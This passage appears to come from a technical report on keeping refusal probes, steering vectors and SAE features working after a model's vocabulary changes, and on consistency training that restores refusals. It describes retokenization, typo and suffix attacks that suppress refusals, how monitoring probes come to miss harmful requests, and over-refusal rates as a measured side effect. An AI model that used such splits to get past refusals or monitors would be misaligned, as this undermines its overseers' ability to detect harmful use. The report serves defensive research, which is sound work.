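1. Use the old probe with its old threshold. This shows what would happen if nobody adjusted the monitor.
2. Keep the old probe, but choose a new threshold that gives the original false-alarm rate.
3. Fit a new probe on the changed model's activations and set its threshold to the same false-alarm rate.

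Suppose a probe originally detected 97% of harmful requests with 1% false alarms. After the vocabulary change, it detects 99% at the old threshold, but with 6% false alarms. If a new threshold restores the original rates, the developer doesn't need to refit the probe. If, at 1% false alarms, the original probe detects only 85% and a refitted probe detects 96%, the developer should switch to the refitted one. If refitting doesn't help either, the developer should try another layer, position or probe design.

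The threshold has to come from harmless messages that the probe didn't train on, and it takes many of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the standard error with n messages is

√(0.01 · 0.99 / n),

which is 0.3 percentage points for 1,000 messages and 0.1 for 10,000. With only 1,000, the real rate could easily be half again as high as the tester intended. The messages should also come from current traffic, including any new language, because the results on unfamiliar datasets were so poor.

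Refitting a probe usually takes little work. The labels apply to the text, so they remain valid under any tokenizer, and the developer only has to run the labeled messages through the changed model and retrain the small classifier. It makes sense to include misspelled versions of the messages and, if users can send token IDs, retokenized ones. All versions of a message should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the probe may be tested on variants of requests it was trained on, and the test will overestimate how well it handles new ones.

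| Change | What to do with the probe |
|---|---|
| New batch size, hardware or numerical format | Count changed verdicts; investigate if there are more than a few per thousand |
| New serving software | Compare token sequences first, then scores |
| New chat template | Check the reading position and refit |
| Added tokens without further training | Test text that contains them; reset or refit if necessary |
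| Added tokens with further training | Run all three comparisons, in old and new languages |
| Tokenizer transplant | Refit by default, and keep the old probe for diagnosis |

The three comparisons should cover misspelled messages as well as clean ones. A probe whose new threshold works on clean text can still miss more than five times as many harmful requests when users make ordinary typing errors, as happened with the last-token probe in Llama.

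## Moving steering vectors and SAE features to a changed model

When a probe misses a harmful request, the model may still be able to refuse it. Researchers can test this by adding the refusal direction to the activations and checking whether the model refuses. Developers may also want to keep their steering vectors and SAE features after a vocabulary change, because finding them again takes labeled prompts or a lot of compute.

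Wolf and colleagues directly tested whether a direction still works when the same model reads text split into different tokens. Whether a direction works in a model with another vocabulary is a separate question, and almost all the evidence on it is indirect.

### Adding the refusal direction to retokenized prompts

Under searched splits, OLMo 2 7B had given unsafe answers to 80 of 200 harmful requests. Wolf and colleagues ran those 80 again while steering the model. They computed the refusal direction at layer 16 from canonical prompts, scaled it to a length of one (r), and changed each activation to

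h + c·r,

where c is the average of h·r over canonical harmful prompts. They did this at the last prompt token and at every token the model then wrote.

The model now refused 63 of the 80 requests (78.7%) and gave unsafe answers to four (5.0%). At least 13 answers were neither refusals nor unsafe. With a random direction of the same length, the model refused no requests and still gave 74 unsafe answers (92.5%).

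The layers above layer 16 could therefore still produce a refusal when the request was retokenized. The altered tokenization left the refusal mechanism intact but did not trigger it, which is consistent with the drop in the refusal probe's accuracy on such prompts.

At the same strength, the direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show that the model recognized these requests as harmful. Steering like this would also be a poor defense. The experiment provides little evidence about steering within the user's text, because the researchers added the direction only in the answer and at the last token of the template, which keeps its canonical tokens.

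Refusals rose with steering strength, from 15% of prompts at half the normal strength to 76% at normal strength and 100% at double strength. If a vocabulary change makes activations longer, a direction that still works could appear to fail at its old strength. Wolf and colleagues collected the figures for different strengths and for harmless prompts before they corrected their chat template, and all the steering tests used one model with its original vocabulary.

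A tokenizer transplant without further training doesn't change the layers that turn the refusal direction into a refusal, so the old direction will probably still work. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Linear maps between models

Two models trained separately use different internal coordinates, so a vector from one usually has no meaning in the other. The usual remedy is to run both models on the same texts, collect pairs of activations, and fit a linear map that turns the old model's activations into the new one's:

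h(new) ≈ A·h(old) + b.

A steering vector is a difference between two average activations, so the offset b cancels out:

(A·h₁ + b) − (A·h₂ + b) = A·(h₁ − h₂).

The vector for the new model is therefore A·v. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that keeps the offset b, so even a vector of zeros would become b and steer the model.

A probe needs a map in the opposite direction, because it has to read the new model's activations as if they came from the old one. If h(old) ≈ D·h(new) + d, a probe with weights w and offset β becomes

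w·(D·h(new) + d) + β.

An SAE needs both maps, since its encoder reads activations and its decoder writes them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit the two maps together and penalize them for failing to undo each other. The SAE's weights then change as follows:

- encoder: W_e·D, with offset W_e·d + b_e
- decoder: A·W_d, with offset A·b_d + b

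### Pairing positions when the tokens differ

To fit a map, the experimenter has to pair each activation in one model with the corresponding activation in the other. If both models use the same tokenizer, the tenth token in one matches the tenth in the other, but different tokenizers can split the same text differently. Suppose one model reads "In 1989 prices fell" as In | 1989 | prices | fell, and the other reads it as In | 198 | 9 | prices | fell. Pairing tokens by position would match "prices" with "9", and every later pair would also be wrong.

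*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) matches activations between models with different tokenizers by comparing the decoded text. If one model's token covers more text than the other's, the algorithm adds tokens to the shorter side until both stretches cover the same text. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of the stretch, where both models have read the same text. This worked more than 99% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B paired with Qwen3 8B.

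*SharedSAE* (2026) uses a similar method to train one set of features for Qwen3, Llama, OLMo 2 and Gemma. Of 4.0 million matched stretches of text, 93% were a single token in all four models. However, the tokenizers produced almost equal numbers of tokens for this text. After a vocabulary extension for Amharic, one new token might correspond to several old ones. The method would keep only the activations at the last of these, so the map might be unreliable for a monitor that reads every token.

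Other methods avoid matching individual tokens. *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) averages activations over each input, which gives one pair of averaged activations per input for two code models with different vocabularies. This is simple, but the resulting map may not be accurate at individual positions. An experimenter can also pair only the activations at the last token of each input.

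Chen and colleagues excluded special tokens, such as chat-turn markers, from the data for their maps. A developer who wants to move a refusal direction should include conversations in the data and pair template positions that serve the same function.

### Transfer through the embedding tables

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved steering vectors between two models without using any texts. They fitted the map that best turns the output vectors of 100,000 tokens in one model into those in the other, then applied it to steering vectors from the middle layers.

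This can work because a token's score is the inner product of its output vector and the model's final activation. Adding that output vector to the activation raises the token's score. A vector added at an earlier layer stays in the residual stream, so it can have a similar effect. The tokens closest to a steering vector often fit its purpose. For example, "wait" was among the closest tokens to a vector that affects how much a model favors immediate rewards.

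Lee and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions. For each of seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, they measured how likely the model was to choose an answer that showed that behavior. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the model's own vectors. But the refusal test was multiple choice, with questions such as "Is there a God?", so it doesn't show whether a transferred vector makes a model refuse harmful requests.

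The models in each pair had the same tokenizer, but the method requires only that they share enough tokens. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have different vocabularies but share enough tokens, so the method would be easy to try on them.

For a transplant without further training, though, using this method is the same as trying the old direction. The shared tokens keep the base model's vectors, so the best map leaves every vector unchanged.

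### Transfer by stitching models together

Chen and colleagues worked with three pairs of models, each with a shared tokenizer. Their maps lose some information. When they ran the lower layers of Gemma 2 2B, mapped the result and finished in the upper layers of Gemma 2 9B, the loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the larger model alone. The typical probability of the correct next token was therefore about

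e^(2.36 − 3.28) ≈ 40%

of its normal value.

The table shows how well SAEs worked in their original model and after transfer to a larger one. Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. Added loss is how much worse the model predicts text when it uses the rebuilt activations.

| Pair | Unexplained variance, original | After transfer | Added loss, original | After transfer |
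|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

These SAEs aren't good enough to use directly, even though the tokenizer never changed. This is partly because the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so its SAE can't cover the larger model's whole space. A transplanted model keeps its size, so it avoids this problem.

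The transferred SAEs were more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, training an SAE to explain about 90% of the variance took 30% to 50% less compute when starting from a transferred SAE than when starting from scratch. Fitting the maps took about 1% of the compute needed to train an SAE.

Steering vectors gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues used them to make Gemma 2 2B answer English prompts in another language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended language.

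| Language | Vector from the 2B model | Vector transferred from the 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 |
| French | 83 | 77 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 |

Transfer generally worked better for languages that were more common in the kind of web text used to fit the maps. Vocabulary extension often adds a rare language, so transfer may work less well there. A developer who fits a map for such a model should include plenty of text in that language.

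### Transfer of refusal and unsafe tool use

Bello and colleagues moved refusal vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which share a tokenizer. The transferred vectors changed responses to harmful requests about as much as vectors found in the receiving model. The test used only 15 responses at each steering strength, so the standard error could be as large as 13 percentage points, and the sample was too small to detect moderate differences reliably. Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and others reported mixed or negative results for linear maps.

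Bello and colleagues propose a hypothesis that covers only models with the same tokenizer and training data. They call the lack of a reliable way to transfer tokenization a major obstacle to moving vectors between model families.

In *PRISM*, the largest recent test, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction linked to harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighborhoods. They fitted their map on harmless inputs only, using the activation at the last input token, and moved the direction from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of responses with an unsafe tool call.

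| Receiving model | Increase, transferred direction | Increase, direction fitted in the receiver | Decrease, transferred direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.0 | 0.9 | Not tested |
| Ministral 3 14B | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.5 | 76.8 | 35.2 |

Neither the transferred directions nor those fitted in the receiver were consistently better. Some of the gaps may come from different steering strengths. In Llama, for example, the transferred direction had half the strength setting of the fitted one.

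Random directions changed the rates in the receiving models by at most 1.6 points, but a direction that Bonás and colleagues built from shuffled labels increased unsafe calls in Llama 3.1 70B by 46.5 points, more than the transferred direction did. This weakens the evidence that the transferred directions were specific to unsafe tool use. A shuffled-label direction is still a weighted sum of real activations, so unlike most random directions, it tends to follow the ways in which the model's activations vary most. An effect larger than that of a random direction is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents a particular behavior.

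The one clear failed transfer was between two very different models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) found a refusal direction in LLaDA 8B, which writes text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Erasing this direction reduced LLaDA's refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 0%, but erasing it from Llama 3 8B, which writes one token at a time, had no measurable effect.

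We can learn almost nothing about vocabularies from this failure. Shnaidman and colleagues used the vector without mapping it into the other model's coordinates, and there is no reason to expect separately trained models to share coordinates, even if they share a tokenizer. The models also differ in architecture.

| Work | Models | Same tokenizer? | How the work pairs activations |
|---|---|---|---|
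| Lee and colleagues | Sizes of Llama 3; sizes of GPT-2 | Yes | Pairs vocabulary entries instead |
| Chen and colleagues | Sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 | Yes | Token by token |
| Bello and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Yes | Same text, same tokens |
| Bonás and colleagues | Sizes of Qwen3.5, Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 | Yes for Llama; probably for the others | Last input token |
| Shnaidman and colleagues | LLaDA 8B to Llama 3 8B | Probably not | No map |

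None of the successful transfers in this table is known to involve a change of vocabulary. They show that a linear map can transfer some directions between models of different sizes, whereas a transplant changes the tokens instead of the size. Readers can check whether a pair of models uses the same vocabulary by encoding a few thousand texts and conversations with both tokenizers and comparing the token IDs.

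### Which SAE features are most exposed

No one appears to have published measurements of SAE features on retokenized text, or before and after a transplant. The expectations below are inferences from how features behave on canonical text.

Many features depend heavily on individual tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the features in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 could be activated by a single token. A minority did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features tended to have more interesting meanings.

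An SAE feature that fires on one particular token should be the most likely to fail, because it may stop firing if the new tokenizer never produces that token. The risk should be greatest in early layers, where the model has not yet combined the pieces of a split word. In the middle layers, the feature may still fire at the last piece of the word.

Number features will probably break if a transplant replaces three-digit tokens with single digits. Vocabulary extension could stop features that respond to a fragment of a word from activating, because the new token replaces the fragment. Features for a topic that people can express in many ways should be less affected.

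Even a small change in an activation can switch a feature off. Suppose a feature's value is w·h + b when that is positive and zero otherwise. With w·h = 5 and b = −4, the value is 1. If splitting the text into different tokens lowers w·h by 20%, to 4, the value falls to zero. The score of a linear probe with the same weights would change by the same amount, but the developer could still read it.

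Counting active features won't reliably reveal this damage, because some SAEs keep a fixed number of features active whatever the input. The Pythia SAE had 16 active features per token both before and after its transfer, but its unexplained variance tripled.

To compare features across tokenizations, an experimenter has to locate the same text in both versions. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for edited prompts by recording which characters a word occupies and reading the last token that overlaps them. This found a position in all 90,000 cases. The same method would work for retokenized text or a new vocabulary. Recording each feature's highest value anywhere in the word would also help, because a feature that moved from the last token to an earlier one could otherwise seem to have disappeared.

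### Testing a direction in the changed model

For a refusal direction, it is usually easier to fit a new one than to build a map. Arditi and colleagues needed 256 labeled prompts, while Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens of text to fit a map. A developer can test the old and new directions together:

1. Find the old layer and template position in the changed model, and check the token sequence by hand.
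2. Add the old direction there without a map.
3. Fit a new direction on the changed model, using the same labeled prompts as before.
4. Prepare several random directions of the same length, and several directions fitted after shuffling the labels.
5. Try each direction at half, normal and double strength on harmful requests that the changed model answers, and on harmless requests. Count refusals, unsafe answers and nonsense.

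If the old and new directions both produce far more refusals than the controls, the refusal mechanism still works and the developer can keep the old direction. In that case, the requests that the model fails to refuse without steering are probably not triggering the mechanism, as in OLMo. If only the new direction works, the activations have changed and the developer should replace the old direction. If neither works, the developer should try other layers and positions before concluding that the mechanism is damaged.

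The angle between the old and new directions is a useful extra check, but it can't replace the behavioral test. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so even 0.3 is far above chance. Yet similar directions can have weak effects. Among the three smaller models Bonás and colleagues tested in five languages, Ministral had the most similar directions across languages (average cosine 0.90) but the smallest effects.

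A map makes more sense when a direction depends on behavior that the changed model rarely shows. Bonás and colleagues fitted their directions to the models' own unsafe tool calls, and a model that makes few such calls provides little data for fitting one. This may be why the transferred direction did so much better in Qwen3.5 27B.

The developer can run the old SAE on the changed model and measure its unexplained variance separately for each language and for text that contains new tokens. If the unexplained variance has risen, continuing to train the old SAE on the changed model's activations will probably take less compute than training a new one from scratch. The features may shift during that training, so the developer should check what each one responds to before using its old label in a monitor.

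## Retraining a model to behave the same under every split

Adding the refusal direction makes OLMo 2 refuse retokenized requests, but also makes it refuse many harmless ones. A more lasting fix is to retrain the model so that its response no longer depends on how the text is split. Wolf and colleagues retrained three chat models this way, but all three kept their original vocabularies. Using the same method after a real vocabulary change would require several modifications.

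### Earlier uses of random splits

Researchers first trained models on random splits to improve translation. In *Subword Regularization* (2018), Taku Kudo varied how each training sentence was split, which gave the model more diverse data with little extra work. Translation improved most where training data was scarce.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* used random splits to break up adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd tokens that an attacker adds to a request to make the model comply. Skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges lowered their success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Because the same splits could weaken refusals when there was no attack, the paper suggested fine-tuning models on random splits too.

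Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, trained models on random splits to teach them spelling. Their method repeatedly picks a token and replaces it with two shorter ones. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, pointed out that this misses some valid splits. For example, it can't split "revolution" into re | vol | ution if the vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution", because the first replacement would have to produce one of them.

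Steger and colleagues therefore drew uniformly from all splits with a given number of extra tokens. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about spelling, then searched for splits that made it answer wrongly. This search reduced the accuracy of a model trained on canonical splits from 94.0% to 6.1%, but one trained on uniformly drawn splits still scored 69.6%. Even without retraining, showing a larger Llama model five solved examples with retokenized questions raised its accuracy under attack from 18.8% to between 45% and 51%. All these tests were multiple choice, so they don't measure refusals.

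In 2024, Chua and others used consistency training to reduce biases such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They collected harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak. They then trained the model to respond to the jailbreak as it had to the plain request, by matching either its written answers or its activations. On one set of harmful requests, matching answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while matching activations cut it only to 52.2%. But after training on matched answers, the model answered 73.1% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, down from 98.1%.

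Training a model to ignore the text a jailbreak adds might also teach it to ignore text that matters. Training it to behave the same under every split avoids this problem because all splits of a prompt decode to the same string and therefore have the same right answer.

### The method of Wolf and colleagues

1. Make two copies of the chat model. The reference stays frozen, and training changes only the student.
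2. Give the reference a prompt in its canonical tokenization and let it write up to 128 tokens of an answer.
3. Draw eight retokenizations of the prompt, with every valid split equally likely. Keep the chat template's tokens canonical.
4. Run the student on the canonical prompt and on each retokenization, and measure how far it departs from the reference each time.
5. Update the student using the canonical prompt and the two retokenizations with the largest differences.

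If d₀ is the difference on the canonical prompt, and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest of the other eight, the loss is

L = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3.

The d₀ term keeps the student from drifting on ordinary prompts. Training on only the two worst retokenizations saved compute and gave about the same unsafe rate as training on all eight.

There are two main ways to measure the differences. Output matching compares next-token probabilities along the reference's answer:

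d = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over every position in the answer and every token v.

Here p is the reference's probability after the canonical prompt, and q is the student's after the retokenized one. Suppose that at one position the reference gives 0.9 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.1 to "Sure", while the student gives 0.5 to each. That position contributes

0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

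Activation matching compares the residual streams at the last prompt token and needs no answer:

d = |h(student) − h(reference)|² / |h(reference)|², averaged over all layers.

The division keeps later layers, where activations are longer, from dominating the loss.

The training target is the reference's own behavior, so nobody has to write refusals. The training run drew 5,600 prompts: 1,547 harmful ones, drawn repeatedly from 320 requests, and the rest ordinary instructions.

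### Why only the prompt changes

Wolf and colleagues prove that retokenizing the answer raises the lowest loss a model can reach, while retokenizing the prompt doesn't.

Suppose the next word of an answer is "cat", and the training program picks one of four equally likely splits of it. Even a model that is certain of the word can't know which split the program picked. Its best strategy is to give each split a probability of one quarter, which costs

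log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

In general, training on random splits raises the minimum loss by the entropy of the splits, so no amount of training can remove this increase. A model that reaches the minimum also writes its own answers in random splits.

With a retokenized prompt, the program picks the split without looking at the answer. Anyone who knows the prompt's text therefore learns nothing more about the answer from its split. If 70% of the correct answers to a prompt are refusals, the figure is 70% under every split. The loss has three parts:

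- the real uncertainty about the answer, given the prompt's text;
- the model's error in predicting the answer's text;
- the cost of any probability it gives to non-canonical splits of the answer.

A model that ignores how the prompt is split and writes canonical answers can bring the last two to zero, so it reaches the same minimum as under canonical training.

The proof applies to an ideal model with unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee that a real model keeps its other abilities after fine-tuning on a few thousand prompts.

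### Results for OLMo 2 7B

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely under searched splits, and the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that it refused. The last column gives the accuracy of the original refusal probe on harmful prompts under searched splits.

| Training | Unsafe answers | Safe prompts refused | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 6.5 | 0.317 |
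| Canonical prompts only | 32.5 | 10.2 | Not reported |
| Output matching, harmless prompts only | 31.5 | 4.5 | 0.333 |
| Output matching | 2.0 | 6.8 | 0.921 |
| Activation matching | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.984 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0 | 23.5 | Not reported |

The researchers searched for new splits against each retrained model, so the low rates don't just reflect resistance to splits that worked on the model before retraining.

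The results of the two matching methods are too close to rank one above the other. Wolf and colleagues trained each with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the prompts. The unsafe rate ranged from 1.0% to 3.0% for output matching and from 1.0% to 8.0% for activation matching.

The model in the last row was trained on standard answers to harmless instructions and on the reference's refusals of harmful ones. Its high refusal rate on safe prompts comes from a single seed, and two other seeds gave 9.2% and 11.0%. A clearer disadvantage is its loss of ability, with a drop of 18.5 points on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 4.6 for output matching.

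Consistency training also helped with typing errors. Eight random character changes had raised the original model's unsafe rate to 19.5%. The rate was 0.0% after output matching and 1.0% after activation matching, although neither model had trained on misspelled text.

The protection was weaker when an attacker combined retokenization with a jailbreak. The combined attack succeeded on 68.0% of requests to the original model, compared with 23.7% after output matching and 12.0% after activation matching.

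### What the training needs

The training splits have to be much finer than the canonical one. The eight retokenizations averaged 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical prompt. When Wolf and colleagues used coarser splits, with 1.28 times as many tokens, output matching left an unsafe rate of 16.5%.

Training also needs harmful prompts. Output matching on harmless prompts alone removed about three quarters of the squared distance between the final-layer activations for retokenized and canonical harmful prompts. Yet the unsafe rate stayed at 31.5%, and the probe hardly improved. Under typing errors, this model gave more unsafe answers than the original did (26.5%). A developer who checked only the average distance between activations would wrongly conclude that the retraining had worked. Training on harmful prompts alone produced a model that refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

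More splits can't replace more prompts, at least for output matching. Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B by reducing the number of different prompts. The table gives the percentage of sampled answers that were unsafe under searched splits, and the points lost on the math test GSM8K.

| Prompts | Splits per prompt | Unsafe answers | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
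| One eighth | 8 | 6.0 | 15.9 |
| One eighth | 64 | 20.6 | 25.9 |

Activation matching seems to need fewer prompts. A version that compares activations along the answer as well as at the last prompt token kept the unsafe rate between 1% and 3% in all of these conditions. Each result comes from one seed.

### Does the old probe still work?

The refusal probe fitted to the original model detected 20 of 63 harmful prompts under attack in that model. Without refitting, it detected about 58 in the model retrained with output matching and 62 in the one retrained with activation matching. The retrained models therefore still represent refusal along much the same direction, and the attack no longer suppresses it.

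The result for activation matching is somewhat expected, because its loss pulls the last prompt token's activation toward its canonical value at every layer, including the one the probe uses. Output matching has no such term, so output matching's score is better evidence that retraining for refusals can also repair a monitor.

These measurements all come from running OLMo on harmful prompts, so a developer would still have to count false alarms on harmless prompts before keeping an old probe and threshold.

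### Costs and other attacks

The next table compares three models. "Suffix" is the unsafe rate under BEAST, an attack that adds 40 adversarial tokens to a request. The last three columns give the original benchmark scores and the changes in percentage points after training. OLMo's unsafe rates come from separate searches, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model and training | Searched splits | Suffix | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
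|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 7B** | 40.0 | 65.5 | 59.7 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| Output matching | 2.8 | 81.6 | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Activations, last prompt token | 3.2 | 45.5 | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Activations, prompt and answer | 4.0 | 74.5 | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 32.0 | 41.0 | 57.5 | 75.9 | 69.3 |
| Output matching | 0.5 | 22.5 | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Activations, last prompt token | 1.5 | 17.0 | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
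| Activations, prompt and answer | 0.5 | 29.5 | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 38.5 | 46.5 | 53.2 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| Output matching | 9.5 | 73.5 | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Activations, last prompt token | 4.0 | 24.5 | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Activations, prompt and answer | 9.5 | 76.0 | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

All three methods protect against retokenization, but none is clearly best overall. Only matching activations at the last prompt token weakened the suffix attack on every model, but it also removed most of Gemma's math ability and halved Llama's MMLU score. The other two methods made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to suffixes. Developers should therefore rerun tests of other attacks after this training, including attacks unrelated to tokenization.

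The drop in instruction following is a particular concern for anyone changing a vocabulary, because transplants and extensions can already damage that ability.

The change in over-refusal depended on the model. OLMo's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts stayed near its original level. Llama's rose from 6% to between 11% and 19%, depending on the method. Gemma's fell from 7% to 3% or 4%, but after activation matching at the last prompt token, 29% of its answers to these prompts were meaningless, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that the resulting model is helpful.

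Some of these side effects may be avoidable. Wolf and colleagues also trained Llama with a smoother rule that gives more weight to splits with larger differences, instead of using only the worst two. This version scored 55.3% on IFEval and refused 8% of safe prompts, compared with 47.7% and 19% under the standard rule. The smoother rule requires three times as many backward passes, the compute-heavy step that computes weight updates, and the comparison used only one seed per rule.

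Consistency training can also spread bad behavior, since it copies the reference behavior, good or bad. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model had refused when they were worded plainly. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that such training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

### Training on retokenized answers

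StochasTok retokenizes the answers as well as the prompts. Steger and colleagues found that pretraining this way raised a small model's perplexity on canonical text from 29.8 to 53.1, where higher perplexity means the model predicts the next token less well. They suggested that later fine-tuning could retokenize only the input.

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo with StochasTok at several strengths. The last column shows how often the model's own output departed from canonical tokens.

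| Attempted splits per token | Unsafe answers, searched splits (%) | Non-canonical output rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 20.5 | 0.06 |
| 1.7 | 11.5 | 0.84 |
| 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.92 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.42 |

At the highest strength, StochasTok preserves refusals almost as well as consistency training, but the model writes non-canonical tokens at a rate of 0.42. With retokenized prompts and canonical answers, the rate stays below 0.001.

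The text would look the same to a reader, but the service would generate more tokens for it, and a probe applied to the answer would receive unusual splits. Checks for non-canonical input would also raise more false alarms in later turns.

### Adapting the method to a new vocabulary

Wolf and colleagues didn't test a model with a replaced or extended vocabulary, and apparently no one else has, so the following adaptation is an untested proposal.

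After a tokenizer transplant, the reference would be the original chat model with its old tokenizer, and the student would be the transplanted model. The student would receive the same text as the new tokenizer's canonical sequence and as random splits into tokens from the new vocabulary.

This changes the role of the d₀ term. In the original method, the student starts as an exact copy of the reference, so d₀ starts at zero and only prevents drift. After a transplant, d₀ starts above zero because it measures the damage the new vocabulary has done on ordinary text. Reducing it becomes the main purpose of the training.

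Output matching needs a new formula because the two models' probabilities refer to different lists of tokens. The simplest solution is to decode the reference's answer to text, encode it with the new tokenizer and train the student to write it:

d = −Σ log q(y_j), summed over the answer's new tokens y_j.

Wolf and colleagues tested this loss with an unchanged vocabulary and got an unsafe rate of 3.0%, close to the 2.0% for full output matching. A developer who wants to use more of the reference's probabilities could instead compare likelihoods over matching stretches of text, as in distillation across tokenizers.

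When a vocabulary is extended, the old model gives the new tokens no probability, so training the student to match the old model's probabilities token by token would teach it never to write them. Training on text re-encoded with the extended vocabulary avoids this.

Activation matching needs fewer changes. If the developer keeps the chat template, both models have the same last prompt token, and a transplant doesn't change the length of the activations. The targets also come from the original model, so this training might keep an old probe usable. However, the new output table could still turn a correct activation at the last prompt token into the wrong first word, and the model might then fail to refuse. Training on the reference's answers as well would therefore be safer. Irpan and colleagues combined both kinds of matching on Gemini and got about the same result as with answers alone,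 so the activation term may need more weight.

The choice of weights to train matters too. Wolf and colleagues updated all the weights in their main experiments, while Irpan and colleagues updated only the attention weights. Training only the attention weights would be a poor choice after a transplant, because new vectors in the embedding tables may be causing the damage.

The original model may be a poor reference for a new language. If it refuses only a third of harmful requests in that language, a model trained to copy it will also fail to refuse the other two thirds. The developer should keep the original model's refusals as training examples and write refusals for the remaining requests.

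Consistency training should probably come after any other training, since ordinary fine-tuning can undo some of the protection. If the developer also fine-tunes on instructions, retokenizing those prompts is an easy precaution. Fine-tuning OLMo on harmless instructions in canonical form raised its unsafe rate under searched splits to 50%. With the same instructions split into about three times as many tokens, the rate was 33%.

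A useful control would be to train a second student on the same prompts and answers, using only the new canonical tokenization. If it refuses ordinary and misspelled requests as reliably as the first student, a service that accepts only text may not need the random splits, which reduce accuracy. A developer who releases the weights would still need them.
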